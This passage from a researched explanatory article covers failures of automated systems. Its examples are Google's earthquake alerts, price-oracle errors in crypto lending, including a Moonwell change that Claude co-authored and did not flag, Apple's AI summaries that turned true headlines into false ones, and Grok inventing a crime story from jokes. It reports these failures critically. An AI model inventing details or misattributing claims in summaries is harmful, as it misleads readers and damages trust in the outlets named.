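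The paper appeared in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the earthquake. In 2023 Google had told the BBC that the system "performed well", although the BBC had searched for months without finding anyone who received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. Elizabeth Reddy, who teaches at the Colorado School of Mines, said she was frustrated that the information had taken so long to emerge. Harold Tobin, a seismologist who runs the earthquake network in the Pacific Northwest, worried that governments might rely on Google instead of building their own systems. Governments facing that choice would have needed to know in 2023 how badly Google's system had failed.

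### Where to set the threshold

Warning people of an earthquake that does not happen has a cost, and so does failing to warn them of a real one. Suppose that p is the probability that strong shaking is coming, H is the harm that a warning would prevent, and C is the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth sending when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (H + C)

If a warning before a real earthquake prevents nine times as much harm as a false alarm causes, then H = 9 and C = 1, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The system should therefore send a warning for a signal with a 20% chance of being real, even though the warning will probably be false, because the expected harm it prevents (0.2 × 9 = 1.8) is greater than the expected harm it causes (0.8 × 1 = 0.8).

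Now suppose a system receives 130 doubtful signals over several years. Ten have an 80% chance of being real, 20 have a 20% chance and 100 have a 2% chance. On average, 14 of them will be real. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Warn when the probability exceeds | Warnings | False alarms | Missed alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 6 | 56 |
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
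| 1% | 130 | 116 | 0 | 116 |

The score for each threshold is the number of false alarms plus nine times the number of missed alarms, and lower is better. Lowering the threshold means acting on weaker signals. Most of these don't come from real earthquakes, so false alarms increase by much more than missed alarms decrease. The 10% threshold has the lowest score of the three, although most of its warnings are false.

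These numbers are invented, and the real ones are difficult to measure. Some evidence suggests that people don't mind an unnecessary phone alert very much. In June 2026, ShakeAlert at first overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California, and alerts reached Reno, more than 180 miles away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Rowe said she would rather have an unnecessary alert than miss one that mattered. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that in Google's surveys, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. However, people who answer a survey inside an alert may like alerts more than those who ignore the survey, and nearly all the alerts were for real earthquakes.

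A false alarm is likely to do more harm when the alert tells people to act. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 359 people in Istanbul were injured during a nearby magnitude 6.2 earthquake in April 2025, mostly because of panic. A false warning of severe shaking could cause similar injuries. If repeated false alarms also lead people to ignore later warnings, correct warnings will prevent less harm. It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds for quiet and loud alerts.

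A better threshold would probably not have prevented either failure. In Nevada, the estimated magnitude of 5.9 was well above every service's minimum, and a threshold high enough to block it would also block warnings of damaging earthquakes. In Turkey, a threshold low enough to trigger loud alerts at an estimated 4.9 would also have triggered them for a great many minor earthquakes. A threshold works only if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

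### How often the warnings are right

False alerts are rare in both systems. KQED reports that ShakeAlert had delivered more than 170 real alerts before the Nevada error, which one of its managers called the system's first completely false alert. Google's system issued alerts for 1,279 events in its first three years, and only three were false, according to a *Science* news story reprinted in UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*. Vibrations from thunderstorms caused some of the false alerts.

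That is a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, but it does not measure how useful the alerts were. Google's alerts for the first Turkish earthquake do not count as false alarms, because the earthquake was real. Among people who answered Google's survey, 36% received their alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. For the last group, the result was much the same as a missed alarm. Wang and colleagues, who include Google employees, found from posts on X that users judged an alert's accuracy largely by whether it came in time.

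The median error in Google's first estimate of magnitude fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, according to Stogaitis. Most of the earthquakes included were much smaller than Turkey's, so the median is a poor guide to errors on the largest ones. ShakeAlert, which uses seismometers, also has trouble with large earthquakes. In December 2024, its first estimate for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California was 5.6 and took 15 seconds, partly because there were few sensors near the source (*ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*).

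Google's revised algorithm did well in the earthquake near Istanbul. It detected the earthquake after 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people, with a median warning of 56 seconds before weak shaking, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Areas close to the source had less warning. This study also comes from Google, which holds the phone data that outsiders would need to check it. Gavin Hayes of USGS has suggested a public archive.

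Google's earthquake alerts faced a harder test on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about a minute apart and killed at least 2,295 people, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026). Venezuela has no national warning system. Google says its alerts reached 11.4 million people, some up to two minutes before the shaking, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026). That would be a great improvement on Turkey, but the total does not show how many people received the loud alert in time to take cover.

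## Lending programs that sell collateral on a price feed

A program that lends cryptocurrency usually cannot reverse the sale of a borrower's collateral if the price that triggered it was wrong, so the borrower has to rely on somebody compensating them. By contrast, USGS can withdraw a false earthquake alert, and US exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash.

These programs, called smart contracts, are stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep and agree on. They run exactly as written whenever someone sends them a valid instruction. Once the network accepts the result, no bank or exchange can delete it. A court can order a person to return tokens, but someone has to find that person first.

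### Collateral, debt and the health factor

Lenders deposit tokens in the program to earn interest. Borrowers deposit one kind of token as collateral and borrow another. The program cannot check a borrower's income or sue for an unpaid debt, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Borrowers accept these terms because they want to spend or trade without selling the tokens they already own.

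The program needs current prices for the collateral and the debt, which it gets from an oracle, a service that delivers outside data to programs on a blockchain. According to a page on Goverland, a website for votes on such programs, common oracles send a new price after a set time, or sooner if the market has moved by more than a set percentage. Between updates, the program uses the old price.

The program measures the safety of each loan with a health factor:

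health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that counts towards covering the debt. With $150 of collateral, a threshold of 0.8 and a debt of $100, the health factor is 150 × 0.8 ÷ 100 = 1.2. If it falls below 1, the program allows liquidation, the forced sale of collateral. If the feed's price for the collateral is 20% too low, the program values the collateral at $120 and the health factor drops to 0.96, although the borrower has done nothing and the market has not moved. A price for the borrowed token that is 30% too high also allows liquidation, because it reduces the health factor to 150 × 0.8 ÷ 130, or about 0.92.

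Most lending programs leave the sale to outsiders, who run bots that look for loans with a health factor below 1. A bot repays part of the debt and receives collateral worth slightly more. Suppose the reward is 8% and the price feed values the collateral 20% too low. A bot that repays $50 then receives collateral with a recorded value of $54 and a true value of $67.50. The recorded health factor rises to 1.06, so the program treats the loan as safe again. The borrower has lost $17.50 and does not get it back, even if the feed corrects the price a minute later.

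The owners of these bots do not need their own money, because they can use flash loans. The borrower takes tokens, uses them and repays them within a single block of transactions, and if the repayment fails, the whole sequence is void. According to slides from a conference at the BIS, an institution that central banks own, flash loans make it less risky to correct price differences between markets, but they can also spread trouble faster, especially if someone can manipulate the oracle.

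### A dollar token at $1.30

DAI is a token designed to be worth one dollar. On 26 November 2020 its price on Coinbase Pro, a large US exchange, jumped to $1.30. The lending program Compound took its prices from Coinbase, so people who had borrowed DAI appeared to owe 30% more. Bots liquidated $88 million of loans, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations*. Compound's previous one-day record was $6.3 million.

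Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that its safeguard compared the Coinbase price with a time-averaged price from Uniswap, a blockchain-based exchange, and allowed a difference of 20%. BitPush, a crypto news site, reports that the price had also risen on Uniswap. The safeguard would accept a Coinbase price of $1.30 if the Uniswap average reached about $1.08 (1.30 ÷ 1.2). Prices on two other exchanges, Kraken and Bitfinex, stayed stable enough that they would not have triggered the liquidations.

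The oracle correctly reported that DAI was trading at $1.30 on Coinbase, but Compound wrongly treated that price as the value of DAI everywhere. The BIS slides suggest deliberate manipulation or a temporary fall in bitcoin as the cause of the rise, but leave the question open.

The 124 affected borrowers bore the loss at first. Compound's token holders, who vote on changes to the program, later approved a payment to them from its reserves, set out in Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021). Bots had repaid 85.2 million DAI of debt and collected an 8% penalty, so the proposal returned 8% of the repaid debt, or 6.8 million DAI. The payment took effect on 17 September 2021, nearly ten months after the liquidations.

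The refund did not fully compensate everyone. At a recorded price of $1.30, a bot that repaid one DAI of a borrower's debt received $1.30 × 1.08, or about $1.40, of collateral. That debt would be worth a dollar again once the price settled, so the borrower lost about 40 cents, of which the refund covered eight.

### A trader who moved the price

The price spike at Mango Markets was deliberate, which nobody has shown of the one in the Compound case. Mango was a trading and lending program that accepted its own token, MNGO, and profits on bets about MNGO's price as collateral for loans. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take opposite sides of a large bet on MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. Few people traded the token, so his purchases raised its price more than tenfold in about half an hour. One of his accounts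 now showed a large profit, and he borrowed about $110 million of other people's tokens against it. When the price of MNGO collapsed, the loans were left with almost no collateral.

Mango's depositors bore the loss. Eisenberg returned about $67 million within days under a deal that Mango's token holders approved, and kept the rest.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025 (TRM Labs, *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*). The judge acquitted Eisenberg of one charge and vacated the convictions on the other two, which left prosecutors free to decide whether to seek a new trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

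The ruling dealt partly with whether New York was the right place for the trial. Prosecutors had argued that it was because a contractor for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped detect the manipulation, and because an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge found neither fact essential to the alleged crimes. On the wire fraud charge, the judge also held that the evidence did not show Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango, which ran on smart contracts.

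The court did not rule that anyone may push up a price to borrow against it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the trading on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market and did not treat Mango's own rules as relevant to that trading. But a fraud law that requires a lie is hard to apply when the only counterparty is a program that reads a price.

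The method still worked in August 2026, when an attacker spent about $7 million buying MAMO, a thinly traded token, and borrowed almost $9 million against it from a lending program called Moonwell. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the attacker later sold the MAMO at an estimated loss of $3.8 million, which would leave a profit of about $5 million. A security firm noticed the attack roughly an hour after it began, and Moonwell then cut its borrowing limits to almost zero.

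Such an attack is profitable when the loans are worth more than the attacker loses on the purchased tokens. A lending program can therefore protect itself by limiting how much people may borrow against a token whose price takes little money to move, regardless of the price the oracle reports.

### A dollar token at 65 cents

On 10 October 2025 President Trump said he would impose an additional 100% tariff on China, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders held with borrowed money. Weiss (2025), in *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*, called it the worst such event in crypto's history. Each forced sale could lower prices and trigger more forced sales, much like the selling in the Flash Crash.

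Much of the argument afterwards concerned Binance, a crypto exchange, and USDe, a token from the Ethena project meant to stay close to one dollar. Binance is a company, not a smart contract, but its computers also valued customers' collateral and closed positions automatically. Bloomberg Law's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reported that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance. Yet Ethena exchanged USDe for a dollar's worth of assets the whole time, according to the newsletter Forward Guidance.

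The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* explains that Binance valued collateral at the prices on its own exchange instead of on markets with more buyers and sellers. When those prices dropped, customers who had put up USDe, wBETH (a token that represents ether) or BNSOL (one that represents solana) saw their collateral lose much of its recorded value. Haseeb Qureshi, an investor at Dragonfly, said Binance had built its oracle (the price feed) badly and liquidated positions that it should have left alone.

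Normally, traders would have bought USDe at 65 cents and exchanged it for a dollar until the gap closed. Qureshi said Binance was too unstable for trading firms to move their tokens, and the timeline in Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* supports him. Transfers within Binance slowed at 21:18 UTC, and USDe rose back above 90 cents shortly after they recovered, between 21:51 and 21:58.

Some critics went further and blamed USDe for the whole cascade. Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, said that Binance had encouraged dangerous borrowing by offering 12% a year on USDe. That return gave customers a reason to borrow against USDe, buy more of it and borrow again. CoinGecko, which tracks crypto prices, notes that Binance and others dispute his account.

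The timing counts against Xu's version. CoinGecko's figures show forced closures peaking at 21:15, when $3.21 billion of positions were closed in one minute. Datawallet reports that Binance's reference prices for USDe, wBETH and BNSOL were distorted between 21:36 and 22:15. If both are right, bad collateral prices could not have started the cascade or caused its worst minute, although they could have harmed Binance's customers and prolonged the selling. CoinGecko's figures need some care, however, because it describes the $6.93 billion closed between 20:50 and 21:30 as about 70% of the total, but that is only 36% of $19 billion.

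Binance later said it had reimbursed users more than $283 million, according to CryptoSlate's *$2B stablecoin depeg exposes cracks in crypto’s ‘synthetic dollar’ system*. It could do so quickly because a company can credit its customers' accounts without a vote. Binance had also known about the weakness, and had announced days before the crash that it would stop using its own market prices for wBETH and BNSOL.

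### A missing multiplication

Moonwell also had trouble in the October crash, when its oracle's prices differed from those on its blockchain's exchanges. Someone used flash loans as collateral, borrowed three tokens at the wrong prices and left about $1.7 million of bad debt (loans without enough collateral). A proposal for token holders to cover the debt from reserves appeared on Alea Research's governance site. On 4 November, Moonwell's oracle priced the token wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, leaving $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

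The error of February 2026 was simpler. It concerned cbETH, a token that represents ether together with the rewards it has earned, so that one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether. To get its price in dollars, a program has to multiply this ratio by the dollar price of ether:

1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200

A change to Moonwell's settings, which took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC on 15 February, left out the multiplication that converts the feed's ratio into a dollar price. The feed's ratio of 1.12 was correct, but Moonwell treated it as a price of $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's account of the mistake.

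A single loan shows why both borrowers and lenders lost money. Suppose a borrower has put up 10 cbETH and owes $10,000, with a threshold of 0.8. To keep the sums simple, assume the bot gets no reward.

| | Correct price | Price of $1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded collateral | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Health factor | 1.76 | 0.0009 |
| Cost to a bot of taking all the collateral | Liquidation not allowed | $11.20 |
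| Debt left after the sale | – | $9,988.80 |

The bot repays $11.20 of the borrower's $10,000 loan and receives collateral tokens worth $22,000. The borrower loses the collateral but keeps the $10,000 they borrowed, a net loss of $12,000. Nobody has a reason to repay the remaining $9,988.80, so it becomes bad debt.

Bots began liquidating loans in the same block as the change and took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the correct price. Other people deposited small amounts of collateral and borrowed cbETH as if it cost a dollar, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. Rekt publishes work by anonymous authors, but its total of $1.78 million in bad debt matches Moonwell's own figure. In Rekt's breakdown by token, cbETH loans account for $1.03 million of that total.

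Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price after four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped new loans but did not protect existing ones. Correcting the price required a vote and a mandatory waiting period, which together took five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime.

Moonwell later counted about 181 borrowers with net losses of $2.68 million up to 18 February, according to MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026). Those losses exceed the value of the 1,096 cbETH, so they probably include later liquidations or other collateral. The recovery plan proposed to pay the borrowers about $310,000 soon, or 12 cents for each dollar lost, and the rest from Moonwell's future income. The plan needed two more votes.

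### Claude's part in the change

The incident became known as a failure of AI-written code because the record of the change lists Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, as a co-author. A human contributor submitted the change. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers also approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast by token holders were in favour.

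The published evidence does not establish who left out the multiplication. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but it attributes other changes to Claude, such as removing an unused line and improving a test so that it rejected prices of zero or below. A price of $1.12 passes that test. The record does show that Claude worked on the change and did not flag the problem. Copilot, the human reviewers and the voters did not flag it either.

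Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, a crypto software company, argued that an automated test would have caught the mistake regardless of who wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible. Comparing the new price of cbETH with the old one would have shown a fall of 99.95% before the change took effect. Ohtamaa also gave the code to Claude and asked which oracle address was wrong. Even a correct answer would be weak evidence that Claude would catch such an error in an ordinary review, where nobody tells the reviewer that there is one.

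Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin thought the main danger of AI was how well it convinces people that their code is good. That may have happened at Moonwell, but nobody has published evidence of what the reviewers thought, and they may just not have checked the price.

### What the defences cost

The simplest protection against one bad price is to take the median of several sources, the middle value when they are put in order. If Coinbase shows $1.30 while Kraken shows $1.01 and Bitfinex $1.00, the median is $1.01, and Compound's borrowers keep their collateral. An attacker has to move at least two of the three prices. But a small token may trade in only a few places, where moving the price takes little money, so a median would help less with MNGO or MAMO. After the October crash, Moonwell's contributors were considering feeds that combine prices from ordinary exchanges and exchanges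 on the blockchain, according to a Moonwell proposal. A median would not have helped in February, because every source would have given the same ratio of 1.12.

Averaging a price over time reduces the effect of brief spikes. If DAI trades at $1.30 for five minutes and at $1.00 for the other 25, its half-hour average is only $1.05. But the average is also slow to reflect real price changes. If a token drops from $100 to $70 and stays there, its half-hour average is still $90 ten minutes later. If the program lends up to 80% of that average, someone can deposit a token worth $70, borrow $72 and never repay the loan.

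In March 2020, delays disrupted collateral sales at MakerDAO, the lending program that issues DAI. As the price of ether fell, people sent so many transactions that network fees rose sharply. According to MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Poll* (2020), its price oracle at times failed to update. The bots meant to bid for borrowers' collateral also had trouble with the fees and could not get enough DAI. Many auctions ended with a winning bid of zero. A better oracle alone would not have prevented this, because the sales also needed competing bidders.

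Programs can also limit how fast a recorded price may rise. This suits tokens like cbETH, whose value in ether should grow slowly and predictably. A later Compound proposal describes such a limit, called CAPO, as protection against sudden or manipulated spikes. The program stores the token's value in ether on a past date, then uses as the limit the highest value that normal growth could have produced since then.

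The limit can also be set wrong. In March 2026 the lending program Aave priced wstETH, another token of this kind, about 2.85% too low because the stored ratio and its date did not match. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) describes the result. Suppose the ratio was 1.20 a year ago and has grown by 3% to 1.236. If the program stores 1.20 with today's date, it allows no growth and values the token 2.9% too low. An error of 2.85% makes any loan with a health factor below about 1.03 eligible for liquidation. Many borrowers kept their loans that close to liquidation because they were borrowing to buy as much wstETH as they could.

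Aave had done better in October 2025, when it treated USDe as equal in value to USDT, a more widely used dollar token. The 65-cent price on Binance therefore caused no liquidations on Aave. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* warns that a fixed price only replaces one risk with another. If Ethena had been unable to pay a dollar for each USDe, Aave would have kept accepting the token at full value, and its lenders would have borne the loss.

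A pause on liquidations gives people time to check a suspicious price. But if the price really is falling, the collateral can become worth less than the debt during the pause. A loan of $100 against $150 of collateral is safe for lenders as long as someone can sell the collateral before its value drops below $100. If the price falls by 40% during the pause, the collateral is worth $90 and the lenders are $10 short.

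Someone must also be able to pause the program or change its price feed, and compulsory votes and waiting periods guard against abuse of that power. *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (The Block, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on voting tokens for a separate, older version of Moonwell, then proposed to take control of that version's main contracts, which held roughly $1.08 million. A waiting period gives other token holders time to notice such a proposal. As a compromise, a program could let a small group suspend liquidations for a few hours without letting it move funds or set prices. Such a group could have responded to the $1.12 price within minutes, but a member with a failing loan would also have had a reason to suspend liquidations.

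## Apple's automatic news summaries and other misread news

Moonwell's program received the correct number for cbETH but treated a ratio as a dollar price. Software can misread accurate text too, for example by dropping a word that a headline depends on or by attributing an action to the wrong person. In late 2024, iPhones began misreading news alerts in this way, turning true headlines into false ones and displaying them under the names of the news organisations that had sent the originals.

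### Several alerts in one line

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools, rewrites the alerts a user has missed from an app as a single line, with semicolons between stories. No editor sees the line before the user does. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, believes that a model with about three billion parameters does this on the phone. That is less than half the size of the Llama 3 model that Kirtac tested on financial news.

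Apple launched its automatic news summaries in the UK in December 2024. That week, some users of the BBC News app saw a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, but he had not shot himself. The BBC's alert had described "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". The model probably misread "shooting", which referred to Thompson's murder, as something Mangione had just done. The BBC said the summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

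News organisations and journalists found more errors between November 2024 and January 2025:

| Outlet | What it had reported | Apple's summary |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| BBC News | Luke Littler won his semi-final at the darts world championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
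| BBC Sport | A gay Brazilian tennis player's openness was having an effect on his sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |
| Telegraph | A supermarket chain backed farmers against the prime minister, Keir Starmer, over inheritance tax | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" |

The evidence is mostly screenshots, and the BBC could not verify the one about Netanyahu. The BBC also had a stake in the dispute, since it was complaining about Apple while reporting on it. But it could compare the summaries with its own alerts, and it published the original Mangione and Littler alerts.

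### Why short summaries go wrong

Apple's model summarizes the text of the alert, not the article, so it has little context. Headline writers have usually cut every word they can, so shortening a headline further can change its meaning. The model dropped "semi-final" from the Littler alert and reported that he had won the championship, and it dropped "warrant" from the Netanyahu alert and reported that he had been arrested.

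An accurate summary can also mislead by leaving out the main news. Sky News had reported that a prison officer was jailed for 15 months after someone filmed her having sex with a prisoner. Apple's summary mentioned only the filming, not the jail term, according to a Sky News report that Newsio (2025) reposted.

In the Telegraph error, deleting a few words changed the subject of the sentence. The original headline was "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid". Removing "Blow to" and "as supermarket giant" leaves the false summary, "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid", in which Starmer supports the people opposing him. A safeguard that rejected any summary containing words not in the original headline would have accepted this one.

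The summary about Rafael Nadal appeared to come from a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a much less famous player, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. The model kept Reis da Silva's nationality but replaced his name with that of Nadal, who is Spanish. It may have combined two people mentioned in the alerts, or added Nadal's name when none of them mentioned him.

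Some later tests show that Apple's model does add information when a text is unclear. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics had the model summarize 70,000 short workplace scenes in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In an invented example, "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late," either person could have been late, and a faithful summary would leave that open. The model's summaries assigned the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In another 900 ambiguous scenes, the model invented a connection 15% of the time.

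These rates do not apply directly to news alerts. AppleInsider notes that the researchers made the texts ambiguous on purpose, whereas most headlines make clear who did what. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains that AI Forensics reached the model through Apple's interface for app developers. A phone may give the model different instructions when it summarises notifications. The tests are still useful because they show that the model tends to settle ambiguous questions instead of leaving them open.

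Putting several stories in one line raises the risk further. Suppose the model summarises each story correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all three stories in a line right is 0.99³, or about 97%. If a million phones each display one such line a day, about 30,000 will show something false each day. By contrast, Quakebot, which filled in a template for the *Los Angeles Times*, could repeat a wrong magnitude from its feed, but it could not turn a correct report into a different story.

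The publisher can do little about an error once it appears. Each phone summarises whichever alerts its owner has missed, so the BBC thinks most people's summaries are probably unique. There is no central copy to correct, and the publisher may learn of a mistake only when a reader sends a screenshot. The publisher could send a correction as a new alert, but the phone might summarise that alert too.

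### From a label to a suspension

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, and Apple declined to comment. Apple first responded in January, on the Monday after the Littler and Nadal errors, when it promised an update that would make clearer which text came from Apple Intelligence. Until then, a small icon had marked the summaries. In its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Apple will more clearly label Apple Intelligence notification summaries soon*, Apple also stressed that the feature was optional and that the original alert was "a quick tap away".

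This defence depended on readers knowing when to tap a summary to check it. "Netanyahu arrested" is short, clear and plausible, so someone who trusts the New York Times has no obvious reason to check it. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users", according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The National Union of Journalists wanted Apple to remove the feature.

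In mid-January, after another error involving the Washington Post, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics and let people turn them off from the lock screen. It also added a notice that the feature was unfinished and might produce unexpected results, as Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reports.

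Berthier said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No current language model could meet that standard. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC, in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, that companies had no systematic way to guarantee accuracy apart from human oversight. Willison also thought a person should review summaries of headlines. Reviewing millions of summaries on separate phones would be impractical, but publishers could write a very short version of each alert, and phones could list those versions unchanged.

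### The return of news summaries

Apple restored the feature in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, and said it had dealt with problems that could cause confusion about headlines. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes a screen where users choose which categories of app to summarise, and says news summaries appear in italics with an Apple Intelligence label. Users who select news see a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

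News summaries then returned to the public version of iOS 26. According to Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*, users can still expand a summary to see the original alerts and can switch summaries off for a single app. The red warning was still there in August 2026, according to Pearl's *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (2026). Pearl also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Apple was negotiating with publishers to use their news in its voice assistant, Siri.

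It is hard to tell how much the summaries have improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported strange news summaries in the test version. A reviewer who used the finished version wrote in TechRadar's *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26* that it still made errors, but more often left out important details. He read both the summaries and the original messages, which took longer than reading the messages alone, so he turned the summaries off. This is one person's experience, but anyone who follows Apple's advice to verify the information will also have to read both.

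### Grok and the basketball player

In 2024 the social network X began showing summaries of trending topics, which its language model, Grok, wrote from popular posts. Editors had checked the headlines that Apple's model summarized, but not these posts, some of which were jokes.

On 16 April 2024, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game. X users joked that he was throwing bricks, slang for bad misses. Grok then produced a news story saying that Thompson had been accused of throwing bricks at houses in Sacramento. It added details that a real crime report might contain, such as broken windows, an investigation by the authorities and a note that Thompson had not issued a statement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* reports that the story reached fifth place on X's trending list.

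A note under the story warned that Grok could make mistakes and asked readers to verify what it wrote. This was harder than checking an Apple summary by tapping it, because Grok's sources were the jokes themselves. PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* reports that many people reposted the story and that Grok seemed to take their comments as confirmation that they were victims too. If Grok did use these posts, its false story had produced its own supporting evidence. Grok may instead have written the story once from the original jokes and never revised it.

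Columbia Journalism Review lists more serious false stories, including one that Narendra Modi had been ejected from India's government and another that Iran had hit Tel Aviv with heavy missiles. Interpreting the posts correctly would have prevented the Thompson story, since most basketball fans understood the joke. But an accurate summary of popular posts can still spread a false rumour if the posts are wrong. To prevent that, X would have needed to check the claims against other sources, whereas Apple only had to preserve the meaning of the alert.

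### How often assistants misreport the news

Apple had not disclosed how many complaints it received about its summaries, and outsiders cannot see the summaries on other people's phones. The best large study of how AI products handle journalism measured a different task, answering people's questions about the news.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the results with the BBC in October 2025. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

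The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing a false claim to a news organisation that had not made it. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Including minor problems, 81% of answers had at least one.

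Gemini accounted for much of the 45%, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three would have averaged about 35%. The gap was largely due to sourcing. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

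The assistants had probably improved since a BBC study published in February 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the part of the new study that was comparable with the old one, since the overall figure was 45%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

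The 45% applies to assistants, which have to find relevant articles, decide which are current, combine them and cite them. They can fail at any of these steps, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Apple's notifications are wrong. A phone already has the alert and the name of the app that sent it, so the most common problem in the study hardly arises. The 20% for major inaccuracies is more relevant to notifications, but it includes outdated information, which is less likely in a new alert than in the old articles an assistant may find.

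Other differences would make notifications worse. Apple's model is small enough to run on a phone, and it has to fit several stories into a line or two, with no room to explain uncertainty. Readers may also be less alert to mistakes when they glance at a headline from a familiar newspaper than when they ask an assistant a question. The study is still strong evidence that language models can misrepresent accurate journalism in many languages and in products from different companies, so English headlines or one faulty release are unlikely to explain Apple's errors.

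The screenshots that reached the BBC don't show how often notification summaries are wrong. Measuring that would require a different test. Researchers could install the same news apps on a group of phones, save every alert and summary for several weeks, and have journalists compare the summaries with the alerts without knowing which outlet or software version they came from.

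## A language-model agent that gave away its wallet, and others that trade

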